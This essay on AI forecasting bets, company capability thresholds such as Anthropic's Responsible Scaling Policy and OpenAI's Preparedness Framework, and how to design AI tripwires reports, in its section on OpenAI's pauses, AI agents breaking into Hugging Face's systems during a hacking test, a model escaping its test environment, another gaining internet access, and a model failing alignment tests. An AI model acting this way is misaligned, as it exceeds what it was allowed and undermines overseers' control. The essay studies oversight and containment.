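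### Marcus's bets

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, has more often expressed his scepticism as a bet. In June 2022, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Elon Musk over his suggestion that AGI would arrive by 2029, in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Musk later guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus described a new bet, which an investor had raised to $10 million. Musk does not appear to have accepted either bet, so he had no obligation to explain himself when 2025 ended without such an AI.

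Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did accept. On 30 December 2024 Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, according to judges whom both men approve. They are:

- following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh
- answering questions about a new novel, including what it leaves unsaid
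- writing short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
- learning almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- writing books good enough for a Pulitzer prize
- writing screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize
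- converting published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The judges are to decide whether AI could do each task at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if no commercial product can do it. Both men agreed in advance that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general, so the loser cannot easily say that the tasks were irrelevant.

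Brundage staked $20,000 to Marcus's $2,000, odds that make sense only for someone at least 91% sure of winning. In January 2025, forecasters answering the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. The financial risk is smaller than it looks, because each man has promised to donate his stake whoever wins, and the result only decides which charity gets it. The terms say that readers should not infer Marcus's confidence from the odds, so it is unknown how much the result should change his mind.

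AI can miss only two tasks, so even if it did everything else on the list, it would still have to produce a Pulitzer-quality book, an Oscar-quality screenplay or a Nobel-quality discovery. The Riemann proof could be awkward to rule on, because the judges would have to decide whether a theorem is a scientific discovery, and whether a proof by a mathematician and an AI together involved "little or no" human help. No ruling is due before 2028. If AI manages seven tasks, Marcus will win, but as with Levy's chess bet, the result alone won't show how close it was.

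### Todd's scorecard

The writer Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. In October 2026 he reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18.

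| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, at the current rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
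| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves an open problem of Millennium Prize standard | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had given the last of these a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off". Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, was one of the few who had predicted it, in July 2025. Marcus dismissed Schmidt's forecast at the time as "pure fantasy", which implied a probability near zero, but he had not said what he would conclude if Schmidt proved right.

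Todd blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often guessed halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also read benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line, when going from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were better afterwards.

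The halfway guess was reasonable if he thought each trend equally likely. It also means that his misses in mathematics and programming should count as one, like those on the benchmarks in the 2022 tournament. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. His revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

These results are mixed for Narayanan and Kapoor. They correctly predicted that there would be no large economic effect, but revenue and the share of work tasks, which measure how much people use AI, both beat expectations. Neither man had published a level of adoption that would be too fast for their theory, so these numbers don't clearly count against it.

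### One signpost or many small surprises?

Todd changed his view because his predictions kept being wrong in the same direction, and no single result seems to have been decisive. Kokotajlo's November revision seems different, because one report supplied most of the reason for it, but he had already moved a long way by then. If his median for AGI is now around the end of 2027, it has moved about three years earlier since January 2026. Half of that shift came in April, after several new models had kept to a fast trend, though none of them stood out.

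The AI Futures Project also combined many small predictions into one estimate of the pace of progress. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the measurable predictions, from the dozens of dated ones in *AI 2027*, with events. It concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A note added later raised this to 75%, and by August the group's range was 70–90%. Because the predictions dated from April 2025, the authors could not tailor them to later events, but they chose afterwards how to combine them. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. At 65% of the scenario's pace, its period of explosive progress would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

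On this evidence, small surprises changed the forecasters' minds more than any named signpost did, though largely through measures they had chosen to watch. They had seldom decided in advance how far a result should shift their forecasts. The project's preferred measure also changed, from time horizons in April to coding uplift in August and the overall pace of research in November. Each change had a respectable reason, but a group that changes its preferred measure every few months can always find one that has recently shifted.

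Forecasters who revise gradually make characteristic errors too. Lifland's median for AGI went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031 in April 2025. Five consecutive moves in the same direction suggest that he was changing his mind too little each time, as Tetlock's experts did. He then added four years to his median before moving it earlier again.

Kokotajlo may have overreacted in revising his forecasts. A consistent forecaster can reverse direction, but if they start at 50% on a yes-or-no question, the squares of all their later changes should add up to 0.25 on average by the time the answer is known. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 in January 2025, so he gave AGI by the end of 2027 about a 50% chance. Suppose he had dropped to 20% a year later and was back at 50% in November 2026. Those two changes of 0.3 would contribute 0.09 each, and from 50% he should expect another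 0.25, for a total of 0.43 instead of 0.25. One person can exceed the average by that much through bad luck, so this does not prove that he overreacted, but another large revision in either direction should make readers more suspicious.

If AGI arrives in 2027, the forecasters were wrong to push their dates back in 2025, when time horizons were already growing faster than before; if it doesn't, the mistake may have been in the November forecasts. Those forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, but the forecasters are campaigning for a slowdown. If they succeed, 2028 could begin without a superhuman AI researcher, and it would remain unclear whether they were right to expect one.

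## Capability thresholds at AI companies

Some AI companies have promised to respond to surprising results by changing what they do, rather than by changing a date as a forecaster might. In an if-then commitment, a developer states in advance that it will add certain safeguards or stop if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. The stated level of ability is a capability threshold, and a threshold with such a promise attached is a tripwire.

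Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. A month later, OpenAI (2023) announced that it was developing its own, the Preparedness Framework. In May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish similar policies. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, 11 companies have followed Anthropic's example.

### What the two companies promised

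Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, requires filters that block dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic left the fourth and higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more. Until 2026, it also promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards.

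Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has had two levels, High and Critical, for three kinds of ability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI improving itself. A model that reaches High must have safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development.

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has four thresholds:

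- AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons
- AI that can replace the few experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind
- AI that people rely on so heavily that it could plausibly commit serious sabotage
- AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research, including research on AI

Anthropic's thresholds don't cover cybersecurity. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls this omission odd. The same hacking ability could therefore cross a threshold at OpenAI but not at Anthropic.

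### Acting on doubt

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, though it had not shown that the model could. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force, a model could keep the ordinary safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so the company had to prove that stricter safeguards were unnecessary. In 1979, the Swedish nuclear inspectorate had instead put the burden of proof on critics, approving a site partly because they had not disproved the industry's case.

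OpenAI reasoned similarly in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a model that can carry out tasks online. It treated the model as High for biological and chemical risks without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. By December, OpenAI was also planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk in cybersecurity (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). In February 2026 it classed a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High for cybersecurity.

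In a post that month about its policy, Anthropic (2026) explained why doubt had become normal. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models are available before such trials end.

A developer that adds safeguards when it is unsure whether a model is dangerous protects people better than one that waits for strong evidence, but its decision gives outsiders less information about the model. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. If the developer would add safeguards to 95% of models with the ability and 60% of those without it, seeing the safeguards should raise the official's estimate only to about 40%. A developer that waited for strong evidence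 might add them to 70% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones. Seeing the safeguards would then raise the estimate to about 86%, but 30% of dangerous models would lack them, instead of 5%.

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. In 2026 it concluded that this had mostly failed, because its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case". The safeguards were more successful. Anthropic said that the policy had pushed it to build better filters, and that it could afford them.

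But they did not always work as promised. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters that it had not noticed earlier.

### Seven revisions

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times, and seven of the revisions changed a threshold or the required response:

| Version | Main changes to thresholds and responses |
|---|---|
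| 2.0, October 2024 | The ability to copy itself and survive independently prompts more testing instead of automatically requiring stricter safeguards; a threshold for AI research is added; a general argument that a model is far from the thresholds replaces fixed tests |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The AI research threshold is split in two; a threshold for helping state weapons programmes is added |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
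| 3.0, February 2026 | The strictest safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The AI research threshold refers to the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity |
| 3.3, May 2026 | The threshold for new chemical and biological weapons is reworded |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The AI research threshold requires a trend that seems likely to accelerate further |

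Some of these changes made the policy stricter, and version 2.0 corrected problems. In the policy's first year, Anthropic had finished one set of tests three days late and had not designed some others to provide the required safety margin. But *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critic's comparison of the first two versions, points out that the policy narrowed from containment, which includes stopping a model from escaping, to only security against theft.

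The charge that companies loosen their commitments just before those commitments would apply rests largely on timing. Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must protect against eight days before it first applied ASL-3. On 10 February 2026 it said it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automated AI research, and two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, a week before the date by which outside evaluators think Anthropic may have crossed the revised threshold.

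Anthropic gave a reason for each change, for example that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger from biological misuse came from large numbers of users getting round the filters. These arguments are sensible, but they were equally so before ASL-3 was about to apply. A company has most reason to examine a rule closely when the rule is about to restrict it, so an honest correction can coincide with a convenient loosening. American regulators avoided a similar embarrassment by moving their nuclear repository date years before it arrived.

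### Two readings of a doubling

The early definitions were poor. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy referred to AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast, or that researchers were twice as productive. Version 3.1 specified the first meaning, and Anthropic said that this did not significantly change the policy.

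The two readings differ greatly. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and better methods make it three times as effective, for a ninefold gain. Two years' progress in one year would be an 81-fold gain. If computing power still tripled, better methods would have to supply a 27-fold gain, which is three normal years of improvement in methods.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which discovering better methods depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. In this model, AI would have to make researchers nine times (three squared) as productive to triple the pace of discovery without more computing power. Someone who had read the threshold as a doubling of productivity would have expected it to be reached long before that.

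Version 3.4 also clarified that the threshold would not be met if progress stayed at its usual pace only because AI was making up for a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic reasoned that the trend might then continue, whereas the threshold was meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. The rule fits that purpose, but it also means that AI could be responsible for much of a company's research without meeting this part of the threshold.

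### Rivals who do not stop

Version 3.0 went beyond rewording by dividing Anthropic's safeguards into those the company planned to adopt whatever its rivals did and those it recommended for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. In April 2025, OpenAI had similarly reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

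GovAI thinks being honest about constraints is better on balance than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. Such commitments do give false reassurance. But companies developed these policies partly to restrain themselves when restraint would put them at a competitive disadvantage, and a promise that depends on what rivals do is weakest in that situation.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic's own protections are worse than theirs. Neither covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, the situation that originally worried Anthropic. Anthropic says it would strongly consider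 pausing in other cases too, but it does not commit to doing so.

### A threshold met by forecast

The automated research threshold was triggered in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing from 10 November, made while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, in which the company said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, probably did not meet the threshold.

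The two statements are compatible. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The second route requires three things:

1. Anthropic observes or expects progress at double both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help.
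2. It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
3. Continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Allowing for expectations makes sense because by the time a new model's test scores show faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. But forecasts are hard for outsiders to check, and Anthropic does not specify in the filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

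The required response is also less demanding than the old one. Anthropic must pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, test its models' alignment, get better at finding ways around its own filters, and publish reports for outside review. Some of this work had begun months earlier. The plan does not require Anthropic to stop training, whereas the promise it dropped in February barred it from continuing without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals were doing.

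Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination. Anthropic told investors that it was "evaluating the implications", and on 2 December it still listed version 3.4 as current.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work in 2026, but only partly because of written thresholds. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was slowing down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the break-in and preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and began rewriting its safety framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls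 as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

It is hard to tell how much the threshold and the break-in each contributed to the pause. The framework requires safeguards while a Critical model is being developed, so OpenAI had a written reason to act. But *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the pause as a response to a model's escape from its test environment. The break-in had already happened, while OpenAI's evidence about the threshold was still preliminary. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September.

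The next pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

During that pause, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI based this decision on test results, before any reported harm from the model. But the tests measured how the model behaved, not the capabilities that the published thresholds cover. OpenAI does not appear to have published a pass mark for these tests in advance.

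| Action | Prompted by |
|---|---|
| Anthropic applies ASL-3, May 2025 | Written threshold, not ruled out |
| OpenAI adds safeguards for High models, from July 2025 | Written threshold, not ruled out |
| OpenAI pauses its largest planned training run, August 2026 | An incident and a written threshold that a model might meet |
| OpenAI pauses frontier training and evaluation, September 2026 | An incident |
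| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Alignment tests |
| Anthropic declares its research threshold met, November 2026 | Written threshold, met by forecast |

On this evidence, written thresholds alone have led to extra safeguards and more reporting, but not to a halt in training. They may still help in deciding when to stop, since OpenAI might have resumed sooner in August without a written threshold.

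OpenAI has since proposed a different approach. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that companies should have to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The developer would need a reason to continue, even if no test had found a dangerous ability. OpenAI described a complete, evidence-based safety argument as a goal, so the strength of the rule will depend on how weak an argument it accepts.

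### Who rules on a threshold

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to protect the company's public mission. Their decisions need approval from the board and the Trust only if they rely heavily on the argument that rivals would create the danger anyway.

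The two people who rule on whether a threshold has been triggered also propose changes to the policy, so they can propose moving the threshold. The board approves changes after consulting the Trust. The Trust must approve the choice of outside reviewers, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

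Outside evaluators gained much better access during 2026. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. By May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

In October, METR's reviewers published another review under terms that still let Anthropic veto it, though Anthropic redacted nothing, according to the disclosure in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That month Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and that it could require narrow redactions to their reports but could not veto them. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations that let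 it redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

For its November estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR relied on interviews with staff and internal data, which the company provided from mid-August to late October. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though companies give it access to their models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

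Anthropic's public report in August had put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner, METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July. Because the result was so close to the threshold, the decision on whether it had been crossed depends heavily on who makes it.

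Readers can't check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers speed up. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is still good evidence that it was not simply approving the company's account. But METR can only contradict Anthropic, because under the policy the company's own executives decide whether to continue.

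### Action without belief, and belief without action

In May 2025 Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold changed what the company did, even though the company remained as uncertain as before about what its model could do. A threshold can have this effect when someone has already decided what to do in case of doubt and is able to do it. Both conditions held for ASL-3. Anthropic thought the safeguards for later levels might be impossible to achieve alone, and it removed the obligation to implement them before any model reached those levels.

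In November 2026, by contrast, beliefs moved much further than actions. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its investigation, called the report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years and thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. She published this four days before Anthropic's filing, so she was responding to METR's measurements, not the company's ruling. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that he had made only minor changes to his view because he had already made major ones. He was surprised that others were surprised, since Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier.

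The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were also worried enough to call for slower development. On 11 September, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Sam Altman had discussed a voluntary pause with OpenAI's staff, to be coordinated with rival companies. The next day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. METR was then partway through the investigation that found Anthropic was improving its own models about twice as fast as a year before.

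## What the cases share and how to design an AI tripwire

By the end of 2026, the AI companies' thresholds had changed the companies' actions more than people's beliefs, while the bets on exams and mathematics had mostly changed beliefs. The table compares both with the older cases.

| Signpost | Named by | Did it trigger? | How people read it | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment falls to 4% after the 1964 tax cut | Council of Economic Advisers | Almost, at 4.1% in December 1965 | The Council claimed victory; Killingsworth credited the war and new definitions | Burns, partly |
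| AI outperforms radiologists in five to ten years | Hinton | Only on some kinds of scan | Hinton said he had meant image analysis | Hinton, on timing |
| Reactor owners show how and where to store waste with complete safety | Swedish government | Yes, by official ruling in 1979 | Critics called the ruling an evasion | No party or leading expert |
| A waste repository opens by 2007–2009 | NRC | No | The NRC moved the date, then dropped it | The NRC, after losing in court |
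| Cores melt once in 20,000 reactor-years | Rasmussen's team | One partly melted after about 450 | Supporters cited the containment, opponents the melt | The public |
| Bacteria with polyoma genes infect mice | NIH | No | NIH was reassured, its critics alarmed | Few; most had moved earlier |
| GM crops do "significant" environmental harm | British ministers | Yes, for two crops of three | Campaigners and industry each stressed the results that suited them | The government, on those two crops |
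| A computer beats Levy at chess by 1978 | Levy and McCarthy | No | Levy found the machine far stronger than he had expected | Levy, who had won |
| A computer beats the world chess champion | Simon; Hofstadter | Yes, in 1997 | Many decided that chess needs no general intelligence | Hofstadter, on chess in 1996 and on AI by 2023 |
| AI gets A's on five of Caplan's six midterms by 2029 | Caplan and Barnett | Not yet; the first A came in 2023 | Caplan accepted the A as real | Caplan, on AI's abilities |
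| AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025 | Christiano and Yudkowsky | Yes | Epoch AI called the contest unusually easy | Neither, in public |
| Two of seven AI milestones arrive by 2026 | Barnett and Besiroglu | Yes, by July 2025 | Barnett said he had chosen them carelessly | Barnett |
| An evaluator finds three dangerous abilities by 2030 | Forecasters in the 2023 study | Open | Open | Open |
| AI's time horizons grow faster than expected | AI Futures Project | Yes, in early 2026 | The group shortened its timelines | Kokotajlo and Lifland |
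| A model might help novices make biological weapons | Anthropic | Not ruled out in May 2025 | Anthropic treated doubt as enough | Anthropic, in conduct only |
| AI progress doubles in pace because of AI | Anthropic | Yes, by forecast, in November 2026 | METR thought July's models might have met it | Cotra and others, because of METR's report |

Most of the people who changed their minds had made the forecast themselves, and they changed their minds only about what it measured. Caplan went from nearly 90% sure of winning his exam bet to 10–15% in three months, but then bet against explosive economic growth. Hinton conceded that he got the date wrong but maintained that he was right about the direction. Barnett is an exception, because losing on narrow benchmarks helped move his date for AI transforming human life from about 2070 to 2047. Hofstadter changed his mind even more, but no single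 event caused it.

People argued much less about whether an event had happened than about what it meant. Sweden is the clearest case of a dispute over whether the event had happened. In most of the other cases, both sides accepted the facts and one or both reinterpreted them. Clearer wording alone would therefore have prevented only the less common kind of failure.

### Nine design features

**Exact wording** can prevent disputes over the result. Sweden's standard of "completely safe" let each party in the coalition expect a different ruling, whereas Levy's bet named a player, a deadline and the kind of match, and nobody disputed that he had won. But Hofstadter, who had only speculated in a book, eventually changed his mind further than anyone who signed precise terms.

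**The measure should have few causes other than the technology.** The British scientists split each field in half, so soil and weather could not explain the difference between the crops. But a war and two changes of definition could all help explain the unemployment rate after 1964. Hinton's case is evidence against needing this feature, because he admitted a mistake even though the number of radiologists depends on much besides software.

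Researchers have struggled to measure cleanly how much AI speeds up AI research. An experiment by METR (2026) broke down because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code a day by spring 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Kwa (2026) points out that this does not mean they did eight times as much research. Assuming each line of code was as good as before, Kwa infers that researchers were more than twice as productive, but some colleagues disagree. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers typically thought AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

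Getting both sides to agree on a test beforehand seems to matter more for persuading opponents than for changing policy. NIH's critics had never accepted weakened bacteria as a fair test, so healthy mice did not reassure them. Isch and colleagues quote a scholar who said that in an adversarial collaboration "we had to all agree up front what a good project looked like". Greenpeace never agreed to the British crop trials, and its members cut down part of one, but two crops were still blocked because of the results.

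**Stating the size of an update in advance** has little support in these cases as a way of changing minds. Christiano published exactly how far a gold medal should move him, but doesn't seem to have said afterward whether it did. Caplan published no such figure and moved about 75 points. Stated numbers can still expose a failure to update. Without them, Tetlock could not have shown that hedgehogs moved only 19% of the prescribed amount.

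**An independent judge** can help. No missed date had stopped the NRC from issuing licences, but a court did. Independence was not enough in Sweden, where a board overrode seven of the eight geologists its own agency had appointed. It was not always necessary either, since Caplan marked GPT-4's exam himself and gave it an A.

**A near date helps.** Caplan got his answer within three months, whereas AI won its medals more than three years after Christiano gave his probabilities. The NRC set dates so far ahead that it could replace each one long before it arrived. California's law has no date, but it doesn't need one because it has been blocking new reactors since 1976.

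**A tripwire should have a rule for near misses and unexpected routes.** Thompson's table of stored positions would have satisfied Levy's bet on a chess ending without any progress in reasoning. Christiano did better by promising to update less if AI won gold without solving the hardest problem, but he never said how much less. Levy's main bet had no rule for near misses, but he still noticed how close the machine had come.

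**The losing side can bear the loss.** Caplan risked $500, and Anthropic could afford the filters that its ASL-3 threshold required. The Swedish state, by contrast, would have owed compensation for idle reactors. Merkel fits less neatly, because she reversed a nuclear policy that her own government had adopted the year before. But with a state election two weeks after Fukushima, keeping the policy may have looked more damaging than dropping it.

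**A tripwire should lead to a set action without a new argument.** Anthropic had decided beforehand what to do if it could not rule out a danger, so its doubts about Claude Opus 4 led directly to safeguards. British ministers had promised only that they would stop if the harm was "significant", and took five months after the spring crop results to announce a decision. But OpenAI halted its frontier training in September 2026 because of an incident, without relying on a written threshold. A fixed response also gives a company a reason to loosen the rule before the rule applies.

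### A worked example

METR's November assessment left open whether AI's contribution to AI research will compound. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the assessment found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra points out that AI therefore has to speed researchers up more and more just to keep progress at its new pace.

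Suppose two forecasters, Ruth and Peter, disagree about which effect will be stronger. Ruth thinks there is a 70% chance that by the end of 2029 some developer will make as much progress in one year as it would have made in ten years at its pace before late 2025. Peter puts the chance at 15%.

A small study suggests that a claim about the pace of AI progress is easier to test than one about catastrophe. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would triple in pace before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups supposed that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%, which closed most of the gap. For extreme events, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving in a year, the experts'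 medians were above 18% and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Supposing that AI progress had tripled in pace did not bring the groups together on these events.

Ruth and Peter could build their tripwire on METR's existing work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's best figure for the current pace is 1.9 times the old one, and that the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. A threefold pace would therefore be a new event. The terms might be:

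1. **Measure:** METR estimates how fast Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, improve between 1 October 2026 and 30 September 2027. It uses the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and divides the result by the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.
2. **Method:** METR publishes its code by 31 January 2027 and does not change it afterwards.
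3. **Trigger:** The tripwire triggers if METR's central estimate is at least three and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI.
4. **Near misses:** If the estimate is between two and three, METR measures again three months later.
5. **Unexpected route:** If the pace triples mainly for another reason, such as more computing power, Ruth and Peter treat it as a near miss, but Anthropic still takes the action.
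6. **Pauses:** Any period in which Anthropic has publicly halted frontier training does not count towards the year.
7. **Judge and date:** METR rules by 31 December 2027. If Anthropic withholds data that METR needs, the company takes the action and neither forecaster updates.
8. **Action:** For 90 days Anthropic keeps every newly trained model out of its own research. It then lets one in only if METR confirms that the company's logs record what its AI systems do.

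Neither Anthropic nor METR has agreed to such terms. The action builds on logging Anthropic already promises in its policy. The terms count only progress that has happened, because outsiders cannot easily check forecasts. Anthropic's November ruling relied on expectations, and its redactions covered forecasts for future models, as Zinner reports.

Forecasts also have less time to become outdated when the date is only a year away. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

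Before the year's results are known, Ruth and Peter write down how likely each result is if the claim is true and if it is false:

| Result | Ruth: if true, if false | Peter: if true, if false | Ruth afterwards | Peter afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripwire triggers | 50%, 10% | 40%, 8% | 92% | 47% |
| Near miss | 40%, 40% | 40%, 32% | 70% | 18% |
| Pace below double | 10%, 50% | 20%, 60% | 32% | 6% |

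Peter thinks the tripwire is five times as likely to trigger if the claim is true as if it is false. If it does trigger, his odds should rise from 15:85 to 75:85, a probability of 47%. If the pace falls below double, Ruth should drop from 70% to 32%.

Ruth and Peter now disagree by 55 percentage points. The gap would shrink to 45 points if the tripwire triggered, to 52 after a near miss, and to 26 if the pace fell below double. Weighting these gaps by the average of their forecasts for the three results gives an expected gap of about 40 points, more than a quarter smaller than today's. The question that Rosenberg and colleagues ranked among the best by value of discrimination closed only about 5% of the disagreement in their study. Ruth and Peter do better partly because their claim is close to what METR measures, and partly because they are invented, and real opponents may give less convenient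 numbers.

### How it could still fail

Measurement error could produce the wrong ruling. If METR's margin of error stays about as wide as it is now, a true pace of 2.5 would be measured as three or more about one time in eight, and a true pace of 3.5 would be measured as below three about one time in six.

The choice of method matters even more. Lorica reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Publishing the code in advance stops anyone from choosing a method to suit the result, but it could lock in a poor method.

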